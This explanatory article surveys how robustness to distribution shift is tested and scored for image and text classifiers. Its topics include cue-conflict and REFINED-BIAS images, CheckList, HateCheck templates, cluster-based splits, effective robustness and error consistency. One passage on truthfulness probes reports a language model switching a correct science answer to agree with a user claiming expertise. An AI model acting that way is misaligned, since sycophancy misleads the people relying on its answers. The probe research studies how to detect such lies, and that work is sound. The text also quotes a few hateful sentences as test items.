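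Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew those edges over unshuffled pictures. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54.0% of its accuracy with the edges alone and 6.9% with full shuffling. The edges alone therefore caused much of the loss, although they also interrupt some real outlines.

### Why the two tests disagree

The conflict test measures which cue determines the label when shape and texture disagree, and the removal test measures how accurate the network is without one of them. The two tests can give opposite results for the same network. Suppose a network adds up points of evidence and needs at least 2 points to give a label. A cat's outline is worth 3 points for "cat" and its fur 5, and an elephant's outline and skin are worth the same for "elephant". A cat with elephant skin scores 3 for "cat" and 5 for "elephant",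 so texture always determines the label in a conflict. But an ordinary cat still scores 3 without its fur and 5 without its outline, so removing either cue doesn't reduce accuracy.

The two studies also define shape and texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues used a picture of many bottles side by side as a "bottle texture", whereas Burgert and colleagues would count each bottle's outline as local shape. A network that recognises small pieces of outline could therefore favour texture in the conflict test and depend on local shape in the removal test.

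There is less disagreement about overall shape. ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle, so it did not need the whole outline of a cat to recognise one. People did not need it either, perhaps because one of the nine pieces can still contain a whole face.

Missing texture may be only part of the reason that networks fail on art and cartoons. ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when a filter weakened the texture in pictures, but more than half on the renditions in ImageNet-R. The comparison is loose because the tests used different pictures and the filter left some texture behind.

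### Separate images for shape and texture

A newer test avoids mixing the cues. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the images with conflicting cues are hard to recognise. When networks trained on ImageNet could choose any of its 1,000 labels, they identified the shape in 4% of the images on average and the texture in 21%. Restricting the choice to a preselected list raised these figures to 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, shape's share of the shape and texture identifications is 16% with all the labels and 40% with the short list, for the same images.

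The share also doesn't measure how well a network uses either cue. Kim and colleagues point out that a network with 8% accuracy on shape and 2% on texture gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images from 20 classes. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. Each image shows only the shape or only the texture. The score for each cue depends on where the correct label comes in the network's ranking of all its labels:

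sensitivity = average of (1 ÷ rank of the correct label)

If the correct label comes first, second and fourth for three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) ÷ 3 = 0.58. Kim and colleagues calculate a preference for texture by dividing sensitivity to texture by the sum of the sensitivities to texture and shape, so 0.5 means no preference. ResNet-50 scored 0.77 on the conflicting images and 0.49 on the new ones. Among 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways, those more sensitive to both cues tended to be more accurate on ImageNet.

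This design has its own weaknesses. The shape and texture scores come from different classes, so a difference between them may partly reflect which classes are easier. Kim and colleagues also selected classes that networks could recognise. They judged the test partly by whether it showed the effects they expected from each training method, such as adversarial training favouring neither cue. If that expectation is wrong, a matching result is not evidence that the test works.

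### Images made from written prompts

Designers can now describe a picture instead of building a 3D scene. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written prompt such as "a wooden bicycle in a library". ImageNet-D, which Chenshuang Zhang and colleagues released in 2024, uses such a model to generate unusual images of objects from 113 classes. Of its 4,835 images, 3,764 have unusual backgrounds, 573 have unusual materials and 498 have unusual textures. Accuracy was up to 60% lower than on ordinary test images, even for CLIP and for chatbots that accept pictures.

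Part of this drop comes from selection, because the designers, like those of ImageNet-A, kept only images that networks got wrong.

A prompt also gives less control than a renderer. Replacing "library" with "beach" may change the bicycle as well as the background. Editing an existing photograph keeps the bicycle the same, but can leave unnatural edges or lighting around it.

Sometimes the image generator doesn't follow the prompt. It might draw a bench with wheels, and if the label comes from the prompt, a classifier that outputs "bench" will be marked wrong. As with photographs, keeping only the images where the classifier is marked wrong increases the share of these bad labels.

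Results can also be circular when the model being tested is related to the one used to make the images. ImageNet-D's images come from Stable Diffusion, and early versions of Stable Diffusion use part of CLIP to process the prompt. If CLIP and the image generator both associate a word with the wrong thing, CLIP's answer may match a label that people would reject. Style transfer has a similar problem, since the standard method uses the features of a VGG network trained on ImageNet. VGG-16, a close relative of that network, had the strongest texture preference in the 2018 results, though the other networks also preferred texture. Geirhos and colleagues reduced one form of this risk by using different style-transfer methods for their training and test images.

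### How people check the images

Human checks can catch bad labels and unrecognisable pictures. For ImageNet-D, crowd workers judged whether they could recognise the intended object and whether it could serve its usual purpose. They agreed with the labels on about 91% of a sample. The other 9% or so are doubtful, and any wrong labels among them would unfairly lower a classifier's score.

Kim and colleagues had 88 people each identify 100 images from their own set and from the cue-conflict set. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

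| Images | Agreement on shape | Agreement on texture |
|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict images | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| REFINED-BIAS | 0.98 | 0.80 |

People often disagreed about the textures in the older images, so a network's failure to name one is weak evidence about how it uses texture.

To check realism, Alcorn and colleagues made 116 pairs of real photographs and matching renders, and judged that most of the renders would pass as photographs if shown alone. But networks may react to artefacts that people don't notice, so designers also need control images made by the same process with nothing unusual in them. The ordinary views of the 30 rendered objects served as controls. Inception-v3 did slightly better on them than on ImageNet's own photographs, so the rendering alone cannot explain its failures on the unusual poses.

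## How is the test built for text?

A text classifier might have to label a post as hateful whichever group it attacks, or a review as negative whether it is about a film or an airline. Topic, wording, target group and register (how formal the writing is) can therefore all vary within a class, but random splits rarely test this variation. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviews 449 papers on generalisation in language processing. It notes that scores on GLUE, a popular set of language tasks, rose from between 60 and 70 to above 90 in less than a year, while other studies found that models with top scores on random splits failed on new topics, genres or groups of people.

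Matched pairs are easy to make for text, though hard to make for dog breeds. A tester can replace "Cuba" with "Canada" in a sentence, leave the rest unchanged, and measure directly whether the classifier's prediction changes. But changing a single word can also change the correct label.

### Rewrites that should keep the label

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method and software tool with three types of test:

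- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known labels, such as "I despised that aircraft" (negative).
- An invariance test rewrites a sentence in a way that should leave the label unchanged.
- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline should not make the output more positive.

The invariance tests covered five sentiment classifiers: commercial ones from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and two networks, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on film reviews. The table shows how often the output changed when it should have stayed the same.

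| Rewrite of a tweet to an airline | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 3.8% | 10.4% |
| Change a person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% |
| Replace a neutral word, such as "the" with "our" | 9.4% | 16.2% |
| Change a place, such as Cuba to Canada | 6.4% | 20.8% |
| Add a random web address or username | 7.4% | 24.8% |

BERT and RoBERTa had scored 92.7% and 94.8% on an ordinary test.

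### Changing only the target group

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, applied the same idea to hate speech. They used HateCheck, a test suite built partly from sentence templates with a slot for the group. It has 421 templates, 325 of them hateful, with versions that are identical except for the group named. The seven groups are women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

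In September 2026 they gave the suite to four language models. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on hateful and harmless items, ranged from 95.3% to 96.6%. But the label changed when only the group was changed in 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4 Preview, 6.2% for DeepSeek Flash, 2.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

To find out which groups the models missed, Wang and Song calculated:

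excess error for a group = its error rate − the average error rate of the other six groups on the same templates

For hateful statements about women, the excess was 8.3 percentage points with Hy4 and 4.4 with DeepSeek. For example, Hy4 did not flag "I really can't stand women like you" but flagged the same sentence about any other group. The models also had to explain their labels. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women, it described the statement as personal or not aimed at a group, but cited protected status when the same sentence was about another group. These explanations may not reflect how the model arrived at its label. The gap remained when the prompt included HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic.

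Differences between groups are harder to interpret without matched sentences. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a moderation model, had an F1 score of 89.6% for hate speech about religion and 78.3% for hate speech about sexuality. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are hateful with the share of hateful items flagged, and is high only if both are.) The two categories have different numbers of texts, so the texts are not matched, and those about sexuality may be harder to classify. Wang and Song found a case of this in HateCheck itself. Models appeared to over-flag harmless sentences about some groups more than others, mostly because the suite includes reclaimed slurs only for certain groups, and most of the difference disappeared on the matched templates.

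### The same rewrite in different tasks

Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues point out in *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) that whether a rewrite preserves a text's label depends on the task. Inserting random words generally leaves the topic of a text unchanged, but can make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. The topic usually depends on a few content words, which remain after the insertion, whereas grammaticality depends on how all the words fit together.

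| Rewrite of "I love this pizza" | Topic | Sentiment | Grammatical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I really love this pizza" | Same | Same | Same |
| "I of love this under pizza" | Same | Same | Changes |
| "I hate this pizza" | Same | Changes | Same |
| "I love this car" | Changes | Same | Same |

Even within one task, whether an edit keeps the label can depend on how it is applied. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested classifiers that decide whether two questions are duplicates. Changing a person's name in both questions should keep the label, but changing it in only one means they are no longer duplicates.

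The label can also depend on which definition the tester uses. HateCheck counts attacks on immigrants as hateful, but the definition that Wang and Song added to the prompt does not mention immigrants. One model became worse at flagging these attacks when the prompt included the definition. Its failures to flag them count as errors under HateCheck's labels, although a person applying the definition strictly might not flag them either.

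### Edits that change the label

A classifier can also be too invariant. One that outputs "positive" for every review passes every invariance test. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) introduced contrast sets, which test for this error. Experts take an item from an existing test set and make a small edit that changes its correct label. One film review complained that the humour fails to connect with the audience. The experts edited it to say that the humour does connect and kept much of the rest the same, which changed the label from negative to positive.

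Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and found that performance was up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests. Writing about 1,000 edited items took roughly a week of one person's work. They advise against choosing edits by looking at a model's output, since the set would then reflect that model's weaknesses.

They also score consistency, the share of sets in which the classifier gets every item right. Suppose it correctly labels 90 of 100 reviews and 80 of the 100 edited versions. It could have got both versions right for anywhere from 70 to 80 reviews. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the expected figure is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. Wang and Song found that the actual figure for such pairs was within 0.8 percentage points of the product of the two accuracies, so consistency may add little for classifiers that are already accurate. It is still useful for detecting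 a classifier that always outputs "positive", which would have zero consistency on these pairs.

A high score on a contrast set does not prove that a classifier has learned the task, because the experts can write only a few of the possible edits. Gardner and colleagues therefore say that contrast sets can reveal failures but cannot rule them out.

### Holding out whole phenomena

A developer whose classifier fails on negation might train it on more sentences with negation. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) introduces BeLUGA, a method for testing whether such training helps beyond the phenomena it covers. BeLUGA uses CheckList's suites, which group test cases into phenomena, such as "a negated positive statement is negative", and phenomena into broader capabilities, such as negation.

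They trained BERT on a mixture of ordinary data and test-suite cases, leaving out one phenomenon, and then tested it on that phenomenon. They repeated this for each phenomenon, then for whole capabilities and for CheckList's three types of test. The scores below combine the pass rate on the suite with accuracy on ordinary data, and are low if either is low.

| What they left out of training | Sentiment | Duplicate questions |
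|---|---|---|
| The whole suite | 72.9 | 74.7 |
| Nothing (new cases of familiar phenomena) | 94.2 | 94.0 |
| One phenomenon at a time | 91.0 | 77.9 |
| One capability at a time | 80.1 | 72.6 |
| One type of test at a time | 71.8 | 75.2 |

For sentiment, most of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar phenomena and some of it to unfamiliar capabilities. For duplicate questions, the gain was 19 points on familiar phenomena but only 3 on unfamiliar ones, and there was no gain on unfamiliar capabilities.

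Training on a closely related phenomenon can even hurt performance. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are duplicates, but the same questions with "lying to" instead of "dating" are not. A classifier trained on only one of these patterns may learn to give every pair of that form the same label, and so mislabel every pair of the other pattern.

Luz de Araujo and Roth also found that a classifier can learn to pass invariance tests by barely varying its output. They took a trained sentiment classifier and trained it further on only the invariance and directional tests. It then labelled 95% of film reviews negative, although only 47% were, and 0.3% of the suite's simple labelled sentences negative, although 43% were.

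### Splitting the data by clusters

Both methods so far require someone to think of the variation in advance. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, instead used a model's embedding to decide which posts to hold out. Their harder version, called Closest-Split, works as follows:

1. Set aside 10% of the posts as an independent test set.
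2. Train a language model to detect hate speech, and record its embedding of each remaining post. The embedding can be compressed to, say, 50 numbers.
3. Group the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that puts each item in the cluster with the nearest centre. Try between 3 and 50 clusters.
4. Put the cluster furthest from the others into the test set, then add its nearest neighbours until the next one would make the set too large.
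5. Fill the remaining places with the individual posts closest to those clusters. The test set should contain 10% of the posts, with the same proportion of each class as the training set.
6. Train a new copy of the model on the rest, test it on the held-out posts, and compare the result with a random split of the same data.

Step 5 keeps the class proportions equal because a change in how common hate speech is could otherwise explain a drop in the score. A second version, Subset-Sum-Split, also holds out whole clusters but doesn't require them to be close together. Its scores fell less and varied more.

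The experiments used four models, including BERT and RoBERTa. On 22,317 posts from Reddit, F1 for the hateful class was about 82% with random splits and mostly between 0 and 25% with Closest-Split. HateXplain contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, labelled hateful, offensive or normal. The average F1 across these classes was between 60% and 66% with random splits and about 36 points lower with Closest-Split, which is no better than guessing.

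Models trained on HateXplain's Closest-Split did about as well as usual on the independent test set, so the training data were not the problem. A split made with one model's embedding was also hard for the other models, although each model usually did slightly worse on the split made with its own embedding.

Because clusters have no names, it is much less clear what kind of variation these splits test than it is in BREEDS, where the designer knows that polar bears are missing from training. Züfle and colleagues looked for simple differences between the training and test posts. On HateXplain, scores fell further when the two sets shared fewer words, but this did not hold on Reddit. The drop in scores had no clear relationship with the number of target groups that were scarce in training.

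In a plot of RoBERTa's embeddings, the held-out posts lay between the normal and hateful regions. Some may be borderline cases that people would also find hard to label, and a human baseline would help check this. Choosing posts by their position in a trained model's embedding also risks selecting for that model's weaknesses, as ImageNet-A does more directly. Züfle and colleagues say the splits are close to a worst case and probably underestimate performance in real use.

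### Held-out topics and styles in recent tests

A split by topic is easier to interpret. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trained detectors of machine-written text on nine of the ten domains in a collection called MAGE and tested them on the tenth. The set of text generators stayed the same, so only the topic domain changed. In all ten rounds, the standard detector did much worse on the held-out domain than on familiar ones.

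*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained moderation models to give paraphrases the same label. The models' labels then changed less often when text was reworded, even in styles absent from that training.

Other recent tests use probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's activations (the lists of numbers that represent text inside the model). *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect harmful requests. Their accuracy was above 98% on data like the training data, but 15 to 99 percentage points lower on data from other sources.

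In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to tell true statements from false ones. They used five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on and generalised well to the other four.

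They did badly on two unfamiliar kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first, the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, a prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement counted as the lie. A probe trained on this second kind scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. This is expected if the probe had learned to recognise factual truth, because the labels were reversed. This part of the test therefore changes the labelling rule as well as the kind of statement.

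A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one. As with retraining the last layer in BREEDS, the activations contained the information, but training on fewer kinds had not produced a probe that could use it across all of them.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether that information remains when the style changes. They added typos to true and false statements, translated them, or rearranged them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda. They trained new probes on each altered version, so a drop in score would reflect a change in the language model's activations, not a mismatch between the probe's training and test styles. With Llama 3.1 8B, probes scored at least 0.96 on a set of simple statements in their original wording, but scores fell as the wording became less predictable to the model. A probe can therefore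 fail on a new style even after training on it, if the model's activations no longer separate true from false statements.

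## How should the results be scored?

The main result of these tests, for text as well as images, is usually the drop from source to target accuracy. This drop can mislead because the target items may be harder for everyone. On ImageNetV2, for example, accuracy fell by about 12 points without any deliberate change of style or setting. Drops are also hard to compare when classifiers start from different source accuracies. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one classifier that goes from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The first loses less, but to tell whether it is unusually robust, we need to know how much classifiers that start at 80% normally lose.

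### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues answer this with a reference group of ordinary classifiers. They plot each one's target accuracy against its source accuracy and fit a line. They then score a new classifier by its distance above or below that line:

effective robustness = target accuracy − the line's value at the same source accuracy

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the plotted points usually follow a curve. To straighten it, Taori and colleagues convert each accuracy *p* to a logit:

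logit(*p*) = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

The logit scale stretches differences between accuracies near 0% or 100%. Going from 98% to 99% is about as large a step as going from 50% to 67%, because both roughly double the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The probit scale has a similar effect but uses the normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2.

Suppose an invented reference group has three classifiers:

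| Source accuracy | Source logit | Target accuracy | Target logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 25% | −1.10 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 75% | 1.10 |

The target logit is always 1.10 below the source logit, so the points form a straight line. Suppose a new training method produces a classifier with 80% source accuracy and 65% target accuracy. Its source logit is 1.39, for which the line gives a target logit of 0.29, or 57% accuracy. Its effective robustness is 65 − 57 = 8 points. The third reference classifier also loses 15 points, but its effective robustness is zero because it lies on the line.

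That reference classifier is still the better choice for someone who just wants correct labels, since its target accuracy is 75%. A training method can raise effective robustness while making a classifier less accurate. On a test with neighbouring video frames, Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's target accuracy by an average of 8.5 points. Effective robustness is useful for studying training methods, but readers also need the target accuracy.

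### The accuracy line

The method works only if ordinary classifiers do lie close to a line. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers, 78 of them with standard training. For the standard group, the line accounted for nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Most methods designed to improve robustness left classifiers on the line. Training on much more data sometimes raised them above it, but usually by only one or two points. (Classifiers trained on web data raise further problems, because it is unclear what their source accuracy should be.)

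On ImageNet-R, by contrast, one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points, so a claim that a method does or doesn't improve robustness should name the test set. No single line fits the relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A. For more accurate networks, each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A.

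*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the finding to more than 3,000 classifiers and several other kinds of image. For example, the line accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy on satellite pictures from later years. Longer training or more data of the same kind moved classifiers along the line but not off it.

Miller and colleagues plotted classifiers' accuracy on a repeat collection of CIFAR-10 against their accuracy on the original test set, and nearest-neighbour lookups also fell on the same line as neural networks. A lookup memorises its training examples by design, so being on the line is no evidence that a classifier has learned an invariance. However, the repeat collection was not designed to differ from the original, so there was no special reason for the lookup to fail.

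Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, networks with 95% accuracy on the source hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on an unfamiliar hospital.

### Objections to the line

Source and target accuracy can also move in opposite directions. For example, if dogs are usually on grass in the source photographs but cats are usually on grass in the target ones, relying more on grass raises a classifier's source accuracy and lowers its target accuracy.

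In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) tested ten trained networks on Camelyon17, retraining the last layer of each for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher source accuracy tended to have lower target accuracy. This pattern disappeared when they plotted only the ten-pass versions of all the networks together. They argue that earlier studies missed it by comparing too narrow a range of classifiers. They also found it, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, but say that it is difficult to estimate how common it is. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to produce it.

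A developer who keeps only the version of a classifier with the highest source accuracy may discard the one that works best on new kinds of instances. Robustness studies should include versions from several stages of training, even if their source accuracy is slightly lower.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) concluded that most leading test sets are unsuitable for measuring reliance on shortcuts. They found that higher source accuracy reliably brings higher target accuracy on these test sets, which means that relying on shortcuts does no visible harm there. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A classifier that relies on the tube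 will do well on any test set of patients who have already been treated, but it could miss the condition in new patients who don't yet have one.

The line can also hide a reversed trend in part of a test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained hundreds or thousands of classifiers for each of several tasks. They then searched the target items for the largest subset on which classifiers with higher source accuracy did worse.

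| Target items | Number | Largest subset with a reversed trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Online comments about unfamiliar groups | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Wildlife pictures from an unfamiliar camera | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Sketches from PACS | 3,929 | 250 |

A search like this could find a reversed trend by luck, so they checked each subset on classifiers not used in the search. Random subsets kept the usual upward trend, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified items showed only a weak one. The check used new classifiers but the same items, so it doesn't show that new X-rays would follow the same pattern.

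The subset for PACS is small, so the line seems a reasonable summary of how classifiers perform when they move from other styles to sketches. A test set whose results follow the line can still measure how much accuracy falls on sketches or new breeds. To detect a shortcut, though, a designer needs items on which the shortcut leads to the wrong label, such as dogs on sofas and cats on grass.

### Human baselines

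Testing people on the same items helps show whether a target set is harder for everyone. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) trained five people to use all 1,000 ImageNet labels and tested them on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people are about equally accurate on both. On the 590 object classes, people were more accurate than the best network by 4% on ImageNet and 10% on ImageNetV2.

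This seems to conflict with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that workers selected ImageNetV2's images less often. But those workers had no such training and were judging whether a picture showed a given class. Shankar and colleagues also collected every valid label for each image, so that a person or network could get credit for naming any object in it. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the networks' drop on ImageNetV2 to images with several valid labels. The images may therefore be harder when only one label counts as correct, but about equally hard when any valid label does.

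A human score also depends on who takes the test. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), two expert annotators had error rates of 5.1% and 12.0%. Knowledge of the classes matters too. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) compares a large network with the best of Shankar and colleagues' five participants. The person was more accurate than the network on objects (99.0% vs. 98.1%) but less accurate on organisms (95.4% vs. 97.4%), which include ImageNet's many dog breeds.

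A fair comparison gives people and networks the same choices. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) did this for 16 broad categories by averaging a network's probabilities for all the ImageNet labels in each category. Much of their data came from the earlier experiments on shape and texture, where brief viewing limited how much people could re-examine each picture. With unlimited time, people might do better on odd poses or sketches, so a report should state the viewing time. Prior knowledge is the hardest condition to equalise, as the bears in the BREEDS study showed.

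These details can change the conclusion. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) report in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* that a known difference in object recognition between people and machines disappeared when the researchers tested both under more equal conditions.

### Error consistency

A network can match people's accuracy while failing on different items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann measure this with error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance. If their accuracies are *p* and *q*:

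chance agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If a person and a network each label 80 of 100 sketches correctly, the agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

| Sketches that both get wrong | Observed agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
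| 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied the measure to the images with conflicting shape and texture. Error consistency averaged 0.33 between people, but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50. These values depend on whether the tester counts shape or texture as correct. Consistency between people and networks was also close to zero on line drawings, which don't have that problem. Networks were more consistent with each other than people were, even when the networks had different designs. Similar errors are necessary but not sufficient to show that two observers use the same strategy.

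*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that the best networks matched or exceeded people's accuracy on distorted images. Networks were still less consistent with people than people were with each other, although this gap was narrowing on some datasets for networks with very large training sets.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) warn in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that error consistency is noisy and hard to interpret when accuracies differ. If the person gets 80 of 100 sketches right and the network gets 60, the highest possible value is 0.55, even if the network fails on every sketch that the person gets wrong. If one observer makes no mistakes, the value is zero however accurate the other is.

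Klein and colleagues recalculated the published results for 52 networks, adding the margins of error that earlier studies had left out. The gap between people and networks remained, but no network clearly differed from those ranked next to it. They recommend at least 1,000 items per observer and accuracies of around 75%.

### The worst subtype

An average can hide poor accuracy on one subtype. If a classifier scores 95% on three new breeds and 35% on a fourth, its average is 80%, but its worst-subtype score is 35%. Miller and colleagues similarly scored classifiers on the satellite pictures by their accuracy in the region of the world where it was lowest.

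The lowest of many scores is partly due to chance. The target half of Living-17 has 34 subtypes with 50 test photographs each. If a classifier's true accuracy were 80% on every subtype, the lowest of the 34 scores would still typically be about 68%. A tester can avoid this bias by using half of each subtype's photographs to find the worst subtype and the other half to score it.

The worst subtype may also be a doubtful member of its class, like the parking meters that BREEDS counts as timepieces.

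### How many subtypes are enough?

The margin of error around a target accuracy depends on what the tester wants to know. Suppose a classifier scores 90%, 80%, 60% and 50% on four unfamiliar breeds, with 500 photographs of each. Its average is 70%. Treating the 2,000 photographs as independent gives:

standard error = √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 2,000) = 1.0 percentage point

The 95% interval is about 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, or 68% to 72%. This is a good estimate of accuracy on more photographs of the same four breeds. But it says little about unfamiliar breeds in general, because the test sampled only four. For that, the tester should treat each breed's score as a single observation. The standard deviation of the four scores is 18.3 points, so:

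standard error = 18.3 ÷ √4 = 9.1 percentage points

With only four observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 3.18. The interval therefore runs from 41% to 99%.

| Design | Interval for the same breeds | Interval for unfamiliar breeds in general |
|---|---|---|
| 4 breeds, 500 photographs each | 68% to 72% | 41% to 99% |
| 40 breeds, 50 photographs each | 68% to 72% | 64% to 76% |

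The second row assumes the same average and spread of scores as the first. Both designs need 2,000 photographs, but the one with more breeds gives a much better estimate for new breeds. With two held-out subtypes, as in each class of Living-17, the multiplier is 12.7, so an interval for a single class is usually too wide to be useful. The calculation also assumes the breeds are a random sample of those users will meet, which is rarely quite true.

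Comparing two classifiers on the same breeds is easier. If the second classifier scores 6, 4, 5 and 5 points higher on the four breeds, the average gain is 5 points, with an interval from 3.7 to 6.3. The breeds differ greatly in difficulty, but this affects both classifiers, so it cancels out when the tester subtracts one score from the other.

Published margins of error often account only for the choice of test images. This is true of the margins around each classifier in Miller and colleagues' plots, so they don't show how much the result might change with a different set of subtypes.

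### Reusing a test set

A target score also becomes less informative if developers use it to choose between versions of a classifier. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and tests them on 1,000 images. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will score about 63% by luck. Recht and colleagues found little sign that years of choosing classifiers this way had inflated scores on ImageNet. Scores on a test set with only a few subtypes may be inflated more easily, because a developer can choose settings that suit those subtypes and no others.

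Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) argue that a training method is incomplete unless its designers also state how to choose between versions of the trained model. When they compared methods under the same conditions on seven datasets, carefully tuned standard training did as well as the best methods designed for new domains.

Choosing a version by source accuracy avoids using the test set, but it can miss the best version, as Teney and colleagues showed. A developer can avoid this by dividing the subtypes into three groups. She might train on terriers, choose between versions using hounds, and keep spaniels for the final test. With styles, she could choose between versions using cartoons and test on sketches. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends using several test domains, so that the result depends less on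 any one of them. The developer should run the final test only once, after making all other choices.

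## Do the tests still work when models are trained on the web?

A developer can hold sketches back for the final test only if she controls the training data. ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs, so the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch are new to a network trained on ImageNet. But CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web, where drawings are common. The images in ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R also came from web searches, so some of the same files may be in CLIP's training data.

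Training data can overlap with a test set in two ways. In sample contamination, the training data contain copies or near-copies of test items. In domain contamination, they contain items in the test set's supposedly new style, even if none is a copy. If the test includes a pencil sketch of a poodle, another copy of that sketch in the training data is sample contamination, and a pencil sketch of a teapot is domain contamination. A developer can find and delete copies, but would have to delete every sketch to make the style new again.

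A milder form of the problem existed before CLIP. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that starting from an already trained network brings that network's whole training dataset into the experiment. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* looked for signs of this by freezing some layers of a network trained on ImageNet, so that further training could not change them. Accuracy on the test domain rose as more layers were frozen. In many settings, the score depended more on the earlier training than on the domains the test's designers supplied.

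### Removing the closest training images

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether close matches in the training data explain CLIP's high scores. They trained their own versions of CLIP on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures, because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data. To save computing time, they first removed pictures that closely resembled others in the collection, which left about 200 million.

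They measured the similarity of two images by the angle between their embeddings. If *t* is the embedding of a test image and *x* that of a training image:

s(*t*, *x*) = (*t* · *x*) ÷ (length of *t* × length of *x*)

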